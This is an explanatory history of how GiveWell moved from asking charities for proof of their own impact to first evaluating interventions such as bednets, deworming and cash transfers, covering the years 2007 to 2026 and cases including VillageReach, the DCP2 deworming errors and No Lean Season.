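# GiveWell's move from judging charities to judging interventions first

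## Why GiveWell began with interventions, 2007 to 2008

GiveWell is an American research organization that recommends charities to donors. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded it in 2007, and in its first year they asked charities to prove that their own work improved people's lives. In 2008 GiveWell began instead with interventions (which it also calls programs), meaning types of aid that many organizations can carry out, such as distributing bednets or treating schoolchildren for intestinal worms. It first reviewed the research on interventions, then looked for charities that delivered the ones with the best support. Researchers had already shown that bednets prevent malaria, so a charity that hands them out no longer had to prove this, but it did have to show that its nets reached people and that people slept under them.

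Karnofsky and Hassenfeld belonged to a group of eight friends in the finance industry who wanted to give money away but could not find out where it would do the most good. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, they asked private foundations to share what they knew, and the foundations refused. They also telephoned charities and asked each one what it did and what evidence it had that its work was effective, as they reported in their business plan, GiveWell's *The Case for the Clear Fund* (2007). The charities could not answer, and an executive at one large organization accused Karnofsky of running a scam. One of the plan's examples is severe diarrhea, which then killed about 1.6 million children a year. Some charities provided clean water, some built latrines and taught hygiene, and some gave out oral rehydration therapy, but a donor could not tell which saved the most children for the money.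 The two founders left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and worked on the search full-time.

Evidence that aid works can concern one organization or a whole type of activity. GiveWell's *Overview of Applicants (Round 1)* describes two applicants from its first year that show the difference. Partners in Health, which brings full health care to poor rural areas, had charity-level evidence from tracking its own clients. The American Red Cross, which applied with a bednet distribution, submitted independent research on similar programs. This is intervention-level evidence because it is relevant to bednet distribution no matter which organization carries it out.

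At either level, the most convincing studies are usually randomized trials, in which researchers decide by chance who receives an intervention and then compare outcomes. GiveWell's *Finals* (2007) gives an example from New York schools, where children randomly assigned to an arts curriculum tested better than those who weren't. Another applicant cited studies in which children in chess programs outperformed children in other activities. Karnofsky was unimpressed because children who sign up for chess probably had better grades to begin with, an explanation that random assignment would have ruled out.

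### The open application of 2007

The founders reasoned that charities would share their files for a chance at a grant. GiveWell went through about 3,500 tax records, wrote to more than 1,000 charities and invited 248 to apply for grants in five causes, three in New York City and two in Africa. For the African causes, global health and poverty, it invited 107 organizations and received 59 applications. Each applicant chose one program and argued for it. GiveWell did not say which kinds of aid it preferred. It wanted documents showing that lives had changed, and some idea of how many lives and by how much.

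Most applicants instead sent descriptions of their activities, anecdotes, newspaper articles, surveys, or proof that the problem they worked on was large. In early childhood care, one of the New York causes, 14 charities applied and none could show what happened to the children once they started school. In September 2007, GiveWell decided to look up which practices research supported and then see which applicants followed them, an early, small-scale use of its later method. The Nurse-Family Partnership eventually won in that cause, mainly because of published academic papers.

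In GiveWell's *Year 1*, a review of the period to April 2008, the founders said they were surprised by how little rigorous evidence there was and how much they had to fill in from public research. Applicants' data on outcomes very rarely amounted to convincing proof. Applicants also did not point the founders to the right studies, and none had mentioned the strongest study of microfinance that the founders found.

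Karnofsky (2012), in *Some History Behind Our Shifting Approach to Research*, later concluded that much of the most convincing evidence was about interventions, and that few charities had in-house evidence that added much to it. The 2008 review doesn't fit this neatly, because GiveWell chose its three recommended charities for saving lives in Africa (Population Services International, Partners in Health and Interplast) primarily on material that only their staff could supply, in one case an unpublished paper. A charity's own records could therefore determine which charity GiveWell picked, but they seldom established that the activity itself improved lives. GiveWell's *Process for Identifying Top Charities* (2013) put this more strongly, stating that GiveWell had never seen highly rigorous evidence of that kind in a charity's internal self-evaluation, though the same page opened the search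 to charities that had run randomized trials of their own programs.

GiveWell also turned to interventions because its application process was too expensive to expand. The founders had assumed that they would have to repeat the whole process every year in every cause, which would take an extremely large staff. Applicants also found it a heavy burden for grants of $25,000 to $40,000. In GiveWell's November 2008 paper *Overview of progress and new evidence since 6/19/2008*, the founders called this approach "bottom-up" and described a "top-down" replacement, in which they would identify promising programs, collect the background research, and involve charities only at the final step, to check that they adhered to a proven program. Much of that research would not have to be repeated every year. The founders now thought they could build a broad resource for no more than $1.6 million a year.

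### Regions, interventions and three tests

In August 2008 GiveWell began to set out its new approach to global health on its blog, though it did not at first commit itself to interventions alone. Its *Region-based vs. program-based approaches to developing-world health* (2008) describes two approaches. A donor can study one part of the world, learn what its people lack, and fund a program that suits them, with Partners in Health as the model. Or a donor can study one intervention, learn the conditions under which it has worked, and fund an organization that repeats it in many places, as Population Services International did with condoms and bednets. A regional program is more likely to fit the people it serves, while a single intervention may be a simpler and cheaper way to deal with a particular health problem.

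GiveWell planned to look at both interventions and regions. By September it had a shortlist of six African countries with heavy disease burdens and tolerable governance, and it was considering India as a second region. Karnofsky's 2012 account of the period mentions only the interventions.

GiveWell's *Selecting program-based health interventions* (2008) required an intervention to be proven, scalable and cost-effective. An intervention counted as proven only if someone had already carried it out and evaluated it carefully and publicly, with strong evidence that it improved lives. The conditions of that evaluation also had to match, in as many relevant ways as possible, the conditions in which charities would carry it out again. This second requirement concerns external validity, the degree to which a result holds in other places, at other times and under other organizations.

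"Scalable" meant that many people still needed the intervention and lacked it, and that donations could pay to repeat it in new areas, with enough record-keeping to be reasonably confident that it was working as intended. The term describes the intervention, and a particular charity may still be unable to use more money, a limit GiveWell later discussed as room for more funding. The 2007 plan gives the example of a program that pays local doctors, which will stall when it runs out of doctors to hire, however much donors give.

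Cost-effectiveness gave more trouble, because it requires a view of what counts as good. The standard unit in global health is the disability-adjusted life-year, or DALY, which GiveWell's *Disability-Adjusted Life Years* (2008) explains as a sum:

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + years lived in poor health, weighted by severity

A woman who dies at 45 but would otherwise have lived to about 84 accounts for about 39 DALYs. A year of blindness has a weight of 0.6, so a condition that permanently blinds five 30-year-olds counts about the same as one that kills three.

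GiveWell declined to make cost per disability-adjusted life year (DALY) averted its central measure. The second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (2006), a large reference work known as DCP2, put vaccination at an average of $7 per DALY averted and surgical services at $136. In GiveWell's *DALYs and disagreement* (2008), Karnofsky complained that such figures hide the choice a donor faces, which might be between preventing a child's death for $200 and repairing a fistula, a severe childbirth injury, for $450. Hassenfeld thought fistula was worse than death, but others disagreed. Karnofsky wanted to show donors the separate outcomes and let them choose. GiveWell's *Cost-effectiveness is in the eye of the beholder* (2008) accordingly lists eight definitions of value, including lives saved, adult lives saved and cases of extreme suffering prevented.

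### The argument for "straightforward" interventions

DCP2 listed many interventions with at least one favorable study, so requiring an intervention to be "proven" in that loose sense did not narrow the field much. GiveWell's *"Straightforward" interventions* (2008) offered a way to narrow it further. It begins from the point that a study shows an intervention worked for certain people, in a certain place, with certain staff under close scrutiny. A donor who pays for the same intervention elsewhere is betting that it will work again with other people and other staff, who are probably not watched as closely.

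The risk of the bet depends on what has to happen between delivery and benefit. Hygiene education works only if people change their habits permanently, and a new community may respond quite differently to the same lessons. Better tuberculosis treatment requires less change from the population but depends heavily on local health workers, their training and their clinics. Vaccination requires no lasting change from the community. Staff can gather people about once a year, vaccinate them and record what they did. If the vaccine is genuine and enough people come, the earlier result should hold in the new community.

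Suppose that a charity vaccinates 10,000 infants in a district where a disease would otherwise kill 5 in every 1,000, and that trials have found the vaccine prevents 85 percent of those deaths. The expected number of deaths averted is 10,000 × 0.005 × 0.85, or about 42. The charity doesn't have to follow the children afterwards to produce this estimate. It reports how many children it vaccinated and how old they were, while the disease rate comes from local statistics and the vaccine's effect from published research.

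Suppose another charity teaches handwashing to 10,000 mothers, and a trial in a different country found that such lessons cut diarrhea by a third. That result depended on how many mothers in the trial kept washing their hands. If the charity's mothers are only half as likely to keep doing so, the benefit falls by roughly half, but the attendance figures stay the same. To detect the difference, the charity must visit homes months later to observe what people do, or measure how often their children fall ill, and either is much more expensive than recording attendance.

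GiveWell found five interventions that met its two conditions. Staff could deliver them infrequently, about every 6 to 12 months, and could directly observe all the behavior that mattered.

| Intervention | What a charity would need to report |
|---|---|
| Vaccination campaigns | Number and age of people vaccinated; local disease rates |
| Mass drug administration, such as deworming | Number and age of people treated; local disease rates |
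| Infrequent vitamin supplements, especially vitamin A | Number and age of people treated; local rates of deficiency |
| Food fortification, such as iodized salt | Amount and circulation of the food; local rates of deficiency |
| One-time surgery, such as cleft palate repair | Each patient's condition; before-and-after pictures |

The right-hand column is missing an entry for how many of the children would have received the vaccine anyway, from the government or another charity. The founders' 2007 plan had named that question as one of the main obstacles to measuring what a charity achieves. Fortified salt also doesn't quite fit, since producers have to keep fortifying it year-round.

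### Easy to verify, or best?

This argument gives no reason to think that interventions a charity can verify more easily do more good. In a comment on GiveWell's *Research agenda* (2008), the September post that confirmed the five, a reader noted that tobacco killed about five million people a year by the World Health Organization's count and that GiveWell had barely mentioned it. GiveWell replied that the best interventions against tobacco were political, and that it had set political work aside for that round, partly because proven and scalable ways to spend money on it seemed particularly hard to find. That may well have been true, but it is a reason about evidence, and tobacco control could still have been the better use of the money.

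Bednets are also missing from the five. GiveWell accepted that they save lives when people use them properly, but wrote in *Worth watching* (2008) that nobody knew the most effective way to ensure that people did. Its *Bednet use* (2008) relays reports of people using nets as fishing gear and bridal veils in Zambia and as ant traps in Uganda. Although the 2008 filter, applied strictly, would have excluded bednets, Karnofsky used them in 2012 as an example of an intervention with strong public evidence, and GiveWell later added them to its priority programs, its label for interventions that made a charity worth investigating.

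GiveWell checked its five types of intervention against two published rankings. It reported in *Cost-effective and straightforward* (2008) that vaccination and deworming accounted for three of the five most cost-effective entries in DCP2's summary list, including the top two. The Copenhagen Consensus, a project that ranks ways of spending aid money, had four of the five types among its top six. This is decent evidence that the filter had not excluded most of the value, but it is weaker than it looks. GiveWell considered the DCP2 list incomplete, and both rankings relied on DALYs, the unit it had just declined to adopt. Interventions whose effects are hard to measure are also unlikely to get confident estimates.

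The better defense of starting with interventions is that GiveWell served individual donors who had no expertise in global health and no personal ties to the organizations they might support. GiveWell thought these donors were better placed to expand what already worked than to explore unproven ideas, which a foundation with its own staff can follow up. The founders had also found that aid programs in the developing world rarely had monitoring thorough enough to track lasting changes in behavior. GiveWell claimed only that the five interventions were the ones it was most likely to be able to recommend with confidence, not that they were easy to carry out or would always work.

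GiveWell's later funding of water projects tested this reasoning. In July 2008, Karnofsky wrote in GiveWell's *A few thoughts on water* that water projects were "pretty far" from what GiveWell was looking for. GiveWell later changed its mind, and since 2022 it has directed more than $150 million to water quality. One grant, of up to $64.7 million according to GiveWell's *Lookback*, went to the charity Evidence Action for chlorine tanks beside rural water points. Villagers must remember to turn a valve each time they fetch water. In 2026 GiveWell explained that it would not renew its support in Malawi and Uganda because independent data had shown that the program reached far fewer people than routine monitoring indicated. The 2008 argument implies this kind of failure for an intervention that depends on daily habits.

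But the program was still good value in part of Uganda by Evidence Action's own standard. In *Following the evidence even when it's hard*, the charity recalculated its costs with the corrected figures. The cost per DALY averted was $1,061 in Malawi, well over its ceiling of $690, and $618 in the part of Uganda where it is keeping the dispensers. The 2008 filter would have excluded this intervention.

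## The intervention list and the search for charities, 2009 to 2011

At the start of 2009, GiveWell still planned to build a database of what every aid charity did. On January 13, in one of the research updates that he and Hassenfeld sent to a public mailing list, Karnofsky said he had dropped the database as "too time-consuming and not valuable enough" (Karnofsky and Hassenfeld, 2009). He and Hassenfeld would instead scan charities' websites quickly to find the ones that focused on the top interventions. Karnofsky was reading the academic literature to identify those interventions, while Hassenfeld looked at the charities. The agenda summary no longer included the visits to particular regions planned in 2008, though Karnofsky still intended to make them. Education moved down the agenda because health had by far the most compelling record of improving lives.

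### Priority programs

The list of priority programs that GiveWell (2009) drew up had ten entries, all in health. An intervention had to pass two tests. It needed a low burden of proof, meaning that research had already tied the treatment so firmly to better health that a charity could make much of its case just by showing that it had delivered it. It also had to be reasonably cheap for what it achieved, in the range of $100 per DALY averted, $50 per year of life significantly changed, or $1,000 per life significantly changed. Four of the ten entries, with GiveWell's best-case figures, were these:

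| Intervention | What has to happen for it to work | Cost per DALY averted | Cost per outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecticide-treated bednets | Infants and pregnant women use the nets consistently | $5 to $31 | $182 to $1,126 per death averted, plus 320 milder malaria episodes |
| Tuberculosis treatment | Patients keep to the drug regimen | $5 to $50 | $150 to $750 per death averted |
| Wider vaccination | Working vaccines reach people at risk | $7 to $438, by region | $205 to $3,540 per death averted |
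| Deworming | The right drugs reach people at risk | $3.36 to $19 | $3.50 per extra year of school attendance |

This filter was looser than the "straightforward" one of 2008. GiveWell still generally excluded interventions that required people to change their behavior, but it made an exception for bednets. It reasoned that past net distributions had a strong enough record that delivery alone gave some confidence, although full confidence required evidence that people used the nets. Condom distribution, at $52 to $112 per DALY, stayed off the list, even though it depends on consistent use much as bednets do.

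GiveWell was also flexible about cost. Malaria drugs made the list at around $150 per DALY and $5,450 per death averted, while water infrastructure did not, despite nearly the same costs ($159 and about $5,000). The difference was that malaria drugs work if patients take them properly, whereas even clean water may not do much for health. Evidence of effectiveness seems to have influenced the choice more than cost did.

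GiveWell (2010) wanted evidence from both small controlled studies, preferably randomized trials, and large-scale successes. Large-scale successes eased the worry from 2008 that a trial's result might not hold elsewhere, but child deaths may have fallen after a national campaign for other reasons, such as rising living standards. GiveWell was most confident when it found both kinds of evidence. For trials, it relied mainly on the Cochrane Library, which publishes reviews of the evidence on health care. For large-scale successes, it used *Millions Saved*, a collection of 20 case studies from the Center for Global Development, a think tank.

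To compare interventions, GiveWell turned to DCP2 and the Copenhagen Consensus, the two rankings it had used to check its choices in 2008. It now acknowledged that these were essentially one source, because their authors overlapped heavily. Dean Jamison, the lead editor of DCP2, had also co-written the Copenhagen Consensus paper on diseases, which set out to build on DCP2. The agreement between the two rankings in 2008 was therefore weaker evidence for GiveWell's choices than it had seemed.

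The list also left out interventions GiveWell hadn't considered. GiveWell generally investigated an intervention only if the Copenhagen Consensus or *Millions Saved* had featured it and a charity under review was doing something similar.

### What the charity still had to show

Bednets show how the work divides between researchers and a charity. This illustration uses a cost of $1,126 per death averted, a figure GiveWell has since replaced. At that cost, $50,000 of nets averts 50,000 ÷ 1,126, or about 44 deaths. Suppose this estimate assumed people would use 80 percent of the nets, but a survey of the charity's distribution finds 60 percent in use. If the benefit falls in proportion, the nets avert 44 × 60/80, or about 33 deaths.

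The $1,126 and the assumed 80 percent come from research the charity took no part in. The charity has to show that it spent the $50,000 on nets that reached people, and has to go back and measure the 60 percent.

The published range matters more than the survey. At $182 per death averted, the bottom of GiveWell's range, the same $50,000 would avert about 275 deaths. Even if a charity monitored its nets perfectly, a donor's estimate of the deaths averted would still be uncertain by a factor of six.

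### Screening the charities

Once it had the list, GiveWell went through charities' websites. It investigated a charity further if the charity passed either of two tests, which GiveWell (2009) published with the results. One was publishing substantial evidence of its own impact, including how it had collected the information. The other was working entirely on priority programs, or showing that at least 75 percent of its recent funding went to them.

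GiveWell variously reported examining 510, "over 500" and "300+" charities. The 510 include 190 that it ruled ineligible because their work was out of scope (research and advocacy, for example), they couldn't take individual donations, they had no website in English, or they spent less than $200,000 a year. The "300+" refers to the remaining 320. GiveWell (2009) also broke the charities down by source and counted 509, including 200 referrals and 107 from a World Health Organization list of health partnerships. At least two names appear twice in that breakdown, so its total is approximate.

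Of the 320 eligible charities, 34 passed: 17 on their choice of intervention alone, 12 on published evidence of impact alone, and five on both. So 17 had published evidence of impact, although GiveWell's *Are charities helping?* (2009) gives the count as 19. Either figure is only about one in twenty of the eligible charities.

A commenter on an internet forum objected that the 75 percent rule tested whether a charity shared GiveWell's priorities, not whether it was cost-effective. In *Our process*, a blog post from November 2009, GiveWell replied that a charity needed to pass only one of the two tests, so it did not have to share GiveWell's priorities. GiveWell could investigate some extra charities, and it used the list to choose them. It would also consider a charity that failed both tests if someone could point GiveWell to the right information.

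That answer is fair as far as the rule goes, but in practice a charity working outside the list had to be one of the very few with published evidence, so sharing GiveWell's priorities was a much easier way to qualify. A lower burden of proof is supposed to have this effect. It is reasonable when the list is right, but it disadvantages a charity whose intervention was good and missing from the list.

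The commenter also disliked the demand that evidence be online. GiveWell said that asking more than 300 charities for their files was impractical, and that the five best-rated charities from its first-year process all had their main evidence on the web or available through it.

GiveWell considered the intervention test the less important one. Most of its high-scoring charities had published evidence, whatever they worked on, so in 2009 GiveWell had only partly moved away from judging charities on their own records. But the 17 charities that passed on their intervention alone included the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a deworming organization that GiveWell named one of its two top charities in 2011.

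### VillageReach

GiveWell's top-rated charity from July 2009 to November 2011 was VillageReach, which passed both tests. Its priority program was vaccination, but its role was to run supply lines. Rural clinics in Cabo Delgado, a province in northern Mozambique, often ran out of vaccines and used to close during working hours so that staff could fetch more. Between 2002 and 2007 VillageReach delivered vaccines to the clinics and supplied them with refrigerators and gas. Researchers had long established that vaccines save lives, but only evidence from the project itself could show whether these deliveries caused more children to get vaccinated.

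In its early review, GiveWell relied largely on an evaluation that VillageReach had published in 2008. The share of clinics out of stock of at least one vaccine had fallen from almost 80 percent in 2004 to below 1 percent in 2006. Coverage with the full course of the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine had risen more than in Niassa, a neighboring province where VillageReach did not work. In a 2010 press release, VillageReach said that vaccination had risen from 68 to 95 percent. It also reported that other charities did little vaccination work in the province where it operated. GiveWell did not find any single piece of this evidence highly compelling, and it suspected that recovery from civil war explained some of the earlier gains. The evidence as a whole persuaded it, however, and it estimated the cost at under $1,000 per infant death averted.

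VillageReach lost the top place because it had enough money. GiveWell had directed more than $1.1 million to it in 2010, which covered its needs for the next year or so. In October 2011, GiveWell told donors to expect a new top charity by December. GiveWell said this was not a "demotion" for VillageReach.

In March 2012 GiveWell reported problems with VillageReach's expansion to other provinces. Other funders had not paid the health workers who made the deliveries, so the workers had stopped, and two provinces had gone without deliveries for several months of 2011. VillageReach now expected roughly twice the original cost and planned to cover four provinces instead of eight.

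GiveWell also re-examined the pilot project. It had copied the chart of vaccine shortages into its 2009 review without asking for the underlying data, which it later listed among its mistakes. When it got the data, GiveWell (2012) found that many clinics had no entry for many months, usually because nobody had visited them. Those clinics were probably more likely than others to have run out of vaccines. The average shortage rate before February 2005 was 53 percent, well below "almost 80." A newer survey also showed a larger rise in vaccination in Niassa than VillageReach's evaluation had, which weakened the comparison a little. But vaccination had stayed flat in most other provinces, which strengthened the case for VillageReach.

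Something other than VillageReach might have raised vaccination rates in both Cabo Delgado and Niassa. GiveWell's *Rethinking VillageReach's pilot project*, from July 2012, reports that USAID staff recalled the two provinces spending an unusually large share of pooled donor money on vaccination, though the agency later said it did not know whether they had. Irish Aid and the World Bank had paid for vaccination work in Niassa, so their funding might have caused the rise there and VillageReach the rise in Cabo Delgado. VillageReach's director in Mozambique replied that it had asked donors about extra money for the province at the time of its evaluation, and none had mentioned any.

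If the deliveries had raised vaccination, coverage should have dropped after VillageReach left in 2007. In VillageReach's own surveys, coverage with the full diphtheria course barely changed, from 92.8 percent in 2008 to 91.9 percent in 2010. A national survey in 2011 found a substantial fall, while Niassa continued to improve. GiveWell had also reported a fall in March 2011, but concluded a year later that it had misread the data. It had used a measure that counted children as vaccinated only if they got every dose at the right age and interval. That measure had dropped largely because more children were getting vaccines too early or too close together, which better deliveries wouldn't fix.

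By June 2013, GiveWell was calling the evidence for the pilot "suggestive but not conclusive," which seems about right. Donors had by then given VillageReach over $2 million on GiveWell's recommendation. GiveWell also concluded that its next two top charities would have been better choices than VillageReach even in 2009. It still considered VillageReach's evaluation of its own work the best it had seen from any charity, and VillageReach had provided the data that revealed the weaknesses.

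### The deworming estimate

The priority list also had a problem with its cost figures. DCP2 estimated that treating soil-transmitted worms cost $3.41 per DALY averted, making it the second-cheapest way to improve health in the volume. This did not fit what GiveWell knew about deworming, and another study had estimated $280. GiveWell corresponded with six scholars for months before it obtained the spreadsheet behind the DCP2 estimate. In September 2011 it published *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming*. The spreadsheet contained five errors, and correcting them all raised the estimate to $326.43. The scholars who had made the estimate confirmed the major errors.

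Nearly all the supposed benefit came from curing one symptom, cognitive impairment caused by roundworm. For Latin America the spreadsheet had 45,060 cases among 208,530 schoolchildren, about 22 percent. Its creator had taken that number from a poorly labeled table in an unpublished paper, where it meant the children *at risk* in every million, of whom only 5 percent had the impairment:

45,060 × 0.05 = 2,253 cases per million children, or about 0.23 percent

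The severity was also wrong. The standard reference tables had switched two disability weights, giving the impairment a weight of 0.463, close to that of blindness, instead of 0.024, the same as anemia. The last two errors concerned whipworm, and fixing them worked partly in deworming's favor. Correcting the duration of one whipworm symptom lowered the estimate from $529 to $326, according to GiveWell's *Some considerations against more investment in cost-effectiveness estimates*.

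A simple check against the official total would have caught this. The spreadsheet's figures implied that roundworm caused about 11.2 million DALYs a year among Latin American schoolchildren, but the official total was 31,000. GiveWell inferred that no worm specialist had ever independently examined the estimate, even though the chapter had 18 authors. On its first attempt, GiveWell itself missed one of the five errors and mishandled the long-term effects. It thought $326 was too pessimistic because DCP2 had ignored those effects, and its own best estimate was $30 to $80.

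The 2009 list used wrong numbers for deworming. The $3.36 at the bottom of its range was a misprint in DCP2 for $336, the cost per DALY of treating schistosomiasis, another worm disease. The $19 at the top matches DCP2's upper figure for treating both kinds of worm together, which depended on the faulty estimate. GiveWell recalculated the combined figure as $177, or $272 without long-term effects. Deworming would have missed the $100 mark on those numbers, though it still passed on GiveWell's own estimate.

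GiveWell became much more reluctant to give any weight to published estimates it could not check. By December 2011 it had explained in a note added to its older pages that DCP2 had influenced which areas it chose to explore, including the priority list, but had not decided its final recommendations. It continued to make rough estimates for particular charities and gave more weight to the quality of the evidence.

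Some readers thought GiveWell had drawn the wrong lesson. The philosopher William MacAskill, then known as Will Crouch, argued in a comment that if a few months' work could correct an estimate by a factor of 100, donors should pay for more research on cost-effectiveness. GiveWell pointed out in the same discussion that the more extreme an estimate is, the more likely it is to contain a large error. Both points hold, but GiveWell's also applies to lists like its own, because someone who picks the interventions that look most cost-effective from a table of rough estimates will tend to pick those with the biggest errors in their favor.

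### The top charities of 2011

GiveWell had expected to cover more and more causes, so that donors could find a good charity in whichever one they cared about. In February 2011 it gave up this aim and decided to look only for outstanding charities, in any cause, and to fill their funding gaps. VillageReach was the only charity its staff felt able to promote without reservation, and it had already passed its $1.5 million fundraising target for the year. The work on education and microfinance had brought in hardly any donations, because most of GiveWell's donors followed its top recommendations.

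The number of causes covered therefore stopped mattering, and GiveWell began to measure its top charities' room for more funding instead. In *GiveWell's plan for 2011*, Karnofsky aimed to find charities that could together absorb at least $3 million. GiveWell was open to "any cause" mostly in principle, because for the time being it gave priority to global health, which it considered the most likely place to find such charities soon.

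The two charities GiveWell chose that November both worked on interventions from the 2009 list. GiveWell's *Top charities for holiday season 2011* (2011) names the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bednets, and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats children for worms. GiveWell now read candidates' internal monitoring reports and budgets, and it preferred to see a charity's work in person before giving it the top rating.

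The Against Malaria Foundation supplied nets to other organizations, which handed them out, so it had to show what happened to nets its own staff did not distribute. Its founder, Rob Mather, described the checks in a comment on GiveWell's announcement. Partners surveyed households beforehand to count sleeping spaces and usable nets. They usually went back within two weeks to check what share of the new nets people had hung, and took action if it was below about 95 percent. They returned after 6, 18, 30 and 42 months to survey 50 households in each area of 1,000 to 2,000. Mather conceded that the surveys were not statistically rigorous, but they did measure net use, which a charity has to supply for the bednet calculation above.

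The Schistosomiasis Control Initiative had less to prove about behavior. It had to show that children got the pills, which, according to the 2009 list, was all deworming needed to work. Treatment records cannot show how much a dewormed child benefits, and researchers later disputed the size of that benefit.

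## From finding charities to commissioning interventions, 2012 to 2026

In July 2012 GiveWell still had only two charities to recommend, both named the previous year, and Karnofsky did not expect to find another like them soon. GiveWell had spent more than three years looking for every charity that focused on the interventions with the best evidence, and there were very few.

Karnofsky thought this was partly because only a small number of interventions had strong evidence behind them. Nearly all of these were in global health and nutrition, perhaps because results in other fields are harder to measure. Governments usually deliver these interventions on a large scale, and big funders often work with governments directly, bringing in charities only for particular tasks. That leaves little room for a charity to start small and grow. Some of the existing specialist charities, including the Schistosomiasis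 Control Initiative, had begun with a very large grant from a big funder.

The founders had also been wrong to expect charities to choose their work as companies do, by settling on a strategy and then looking for investors. When GiveWell asked charities what they would do with more unrestricted money, many listed several possibilities and asked which one GiveWell preferred. Karnofsky had the impression that funders often set the agenda, and that a charity with several funders ended up with a mixture of activities.

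Until then GiveWell had been what Karnofsky called "passive": it looked for good organizations that already existed and gave them money without conditions. He doubted that it could stay passive and keep insisting on proven, cost-effective work. If it waited for suitable charities to appear, it would have so little to do that it would probably either shrink or examine its existing top charities more deeply. It could instead look into clean water and surgery, but he expected weaker evidence or worse value there. He thought either course would waste a lot of potential. GiveWell explored less proven kinds of giving through a separate project, GiveWell Labs. Its work on proven interventions gradually became less passive over more than a decade.

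### Cash transfers and the 2013 rule

Karnofsky's forecast proved wrong before the year ended. GiveWell's *Our top charities for the 2012 giving season* (2012) added GiveDirectly to the list in second place. The charity gives money to extremely poor people with no conditions, and it aimed to give them 90 cents of every dollar it spent. GiveWell had been following it since 2011 but had wanted to see a track record first.

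GiveWell thought that cash faced "an unusually low burden of proof." It counted extra wealth as a benefit in itself, so a cash charity could make much of its case by showing that poor people had received the money. Studies also found that recipients consumed more, especially food, and found little evidence that they spent most of the money on alcohol, as some feared. There were hints that recipients invested some of the money and earned about 20 percent a year, though GiveWell was less confident about that.

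GiveWell guessed that bednets and deworming both did more good per dollar than cash, yet it ranked GiveDirectly, which gives cash, above the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a deworming group. It had very high confidence in GiveDirectly as an organization but had sometimes struggled to understand what the deworming group was doing. So a charity's own qualities still affected its rank, even though its intervention could get it onto the list.

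In the rest of that year's search, GiveWell started from two promising interventions, immunization and salt iodization, and looked for ways to fund more of them. It found none where extra donations would directly reach more people.

In November 2013, GiveWell said that to become a top charity, a charity had to either focus on a priority program or conduct compelling monitoring of its own work, such as a randomized trial. With the second option, GiveWell revived its 2007 demand for charities willing to test themselves. Its examples were Development Media International, which uses mass media to change health behavior, and Living Goods. But the trial of the media campaigns had disappointing results, and in 2016 GiveWell did not expect either charity to become a top charity that year.

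For a charity that qualified through its intervention, GiveWell split the question "Does it work?" into two. It examined the research on the intervention, including whether the results were likely to hold in larger programs. It then used the charity's internal reports, interviews and at least one site visit to judge whether the charity was carrying out the intervention well. In some cases it also asked whether the charity added much to what would have happened anyway. GiveWell estimated the cost of the program as the charity ran it, which could differ from the cost in a trial.

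Salt iodization shows why GiveWell had to judge charities as well as interventions. GiveWell (2017) rated the evidence for iodization as reasonably strong. But in 2015, when GiveWell investigated two charities that promoted iodized salt, it could not find compelling evidence that either had contributed to the success of iodization programs, so the evidence for iodization gave donors little reason to fund them.

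### From searching to building

In early 2016 GiveWell asked its staff and a few followers to estimate how likely each candidate was to become a top charity if GiveWell investigated it. It then talked to several candidates and became more pessimistic. In April it announced that investigating charities "based largely on which interventions they carry out" had "limited promise." It believed it had already found most of the strongest ones.

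GiveWell's 2017 list had 27 priority programs, compared with ten in 2009, and GiveWell now gave more weight to external validity and less to estimated cost-effectiveness. But it was short of organizations that could deliver these programs, show that they had done so, and use more money. It therefore planned to help create them by giving early funding to new organizations, paying for research on interventions that might qualify, and helping existing charities improve their monitoring. It had started making grants of this kind in 2014.

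By 2021 GiveWell was directing about $190 million a year, a little over a third of its grants, to programs outside its list of top charities. In August 2022, *Changes to our top charity criteria, and a new giving option* announced a narrower list and an All Grants Fund, which could pay for any program that met GiveWell's cost-effectiveness bar, on the list or not. A top charity program now had to have received at least $10 million in one grant, or $20 million in several, and at least a year of GiveWell's support. It had to be highly likely to bring substantial benefit, and the case for funding it usually had to rest on that benefit, not on what GiveWell might learn. It also needed funding gaps, and filling them had to be at least ten times as cost-effective as cash transfers.

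GiveDirectly failed the last test. Cash transfers had qualified in 2012 because they needed so little proof, but GiveWell now used them as the benchmark for everything else and had found funding needs that it rated ten times as cost-effective. Apart from incentive grants, GiveWell had not directed marginal funding to GiveDirectly since 2015.

Four deworming programs, run by the END Fund, Evidence Action, Sightsavers and the SCI Foundation (formerly the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative), lost their status for a different reason. GiveWell thought there was a small chance that deworming led to large income gains later in life. Because the pills are so cheap, this made the average benefit per dollar high, but the chance of a substantial benefit was too low for the programs to keep their status. Green (2022), in *GiveWell drops four deworming programs*, called deworming a "poster child" of affordable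 aid.

A commenter congratulated GiveWell on changing its mind about the deworming evidence. A staff member replied that GiveWell had not changed its mind and would continue to fund deworming from other funds. That is consistent, but it means that one of the two top charities of 2011 worked on an intervention that GiveWell would no longer recommend to donors who wanted confidence.

An internal GiveWell document named the four remaining programs: the Against Malaria Foundation, Malaria Consortium, Helen Keller's vitamin A program and New Incentives. New Incentives, which pays caregivers to have their infants vaccinated, is the best evidence for the strategy of building organizations. An early grant of $100,000 helped start it, according to GiveWell's *Footnotes* to the announcement. Another program that GiveWell supported this way did worse.

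### No Lean Season

In northern Bangladesh, farm work is scarce in the months before the main harvest, and many families eat fewer meals. Some send a man to work elsewhere in the country, but others cannot afford the bus fare and the first nights' lodging. No Lean Season, a program of Evidence Action, offered them a small interest-free loan for the journey.

The first trial, in 2008, raised the share of households sending a migrant from 36 to 58 percent, according to VoxDev's *The path to scale*. Spending rose by 30 to 35 percent, and people ate 550 to 700 more calories a day. GiveWell made the program a top charity in November 2017, estimating that it was about five times as cost-effective as cash. By then there had been three trials, and larger ones followed:

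| Year | Scale | Effect on migration |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1,292 households | Large increase |
| 2013 | Small trial, unpublished as of 2018 | None, possibly because of political violence |
| 2014 | 5,764 households | Large increase |
| 2017 | Loans offered to 158,155 households | No effect found |
| 2018 | More than 150,000 households | At most 12 percentage points in the original districts, none in new ones |

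The 2017 result led GiveWell and Evidence Action to agree that the program should leave the list, as GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status* explained in November 2018. GiveWell had expected the program to achieve 80 percent of the extra migration seen in the most successful version of the 2014 trial, but now expected 40 percent. That halved the estimated cost-effectiveness, which on the 2017 figure would be about two and a half times that of cash.

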